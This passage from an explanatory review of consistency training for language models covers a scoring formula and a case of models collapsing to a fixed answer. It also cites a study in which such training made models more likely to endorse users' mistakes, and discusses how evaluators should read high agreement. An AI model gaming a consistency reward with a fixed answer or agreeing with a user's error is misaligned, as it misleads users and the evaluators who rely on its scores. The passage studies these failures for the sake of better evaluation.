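where L measures performance against correct answers or another outside standard, C measures consistency, and λ sets the weight on consistency. Suppose L is accuracy and C is agreement. A model with 44% accuracy and 60% agreement scores 0.44 + 0.6λ, and one that always answers 1 and is right 2.4% of the time scores 0.024 + λ. The honest attempt wins as long as λ is below about 1.04. This answers the failure on questions like those with known answers. It gives less protection in a domain without them, where a model could still earn the consistency reward with a fixed answer.

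They also propose applying consistency training afterwards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shafayat and colleagues' training already included a small penalty of this kind, and the model still collapsed. A larger penalty might have prevented the collapse, but would also have limited what the model could learn.

Consistency training can also reinforce bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced cheating on tasks, but they usually made models more likely to endorse a user's mistake, such as the claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced this fault. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens unstable faults and strengthens stable ones.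 Pres and colleagues cite this result, which is awkward for them because agreeing with users is their leading example of a fault that consistency training should fix.

### Reading high agreement after this training

Agreement may mean something different after a model has been trained on it. Before training, Wilson and colleagues' model got 74.7% of MATH-500 right with a 64-sample vote. Suppose training had only raised the probability of each question's leading answer to 1. Agreement would then be perfect on every question, but a quarter of the answers would still be wrong. The expected calibration error would be 0.25 and the AUROC 0.5, so agreement would no longer help an evaluator decide which answers to trust.

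Without an answer key, an evaluator can still count how often the model gives the same answer to different questions. This would expose a model that answers 1 to everything, but not one that consistently gives a different wrong answer to each question. To find those errors, the evaluator needs some correct answers. A random 1% of DAPO is about 174 problems, and if a model got 80% of them right, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

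A consistency test is more informative when it uses a kind of change that training didn't reward. If a model was trained to agree across paraphrases, its stability under rewording may only reflect that training, so it would be better to change the numbers or reverse the problem. The evaluator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, which a high agreement score doesn't reveal.
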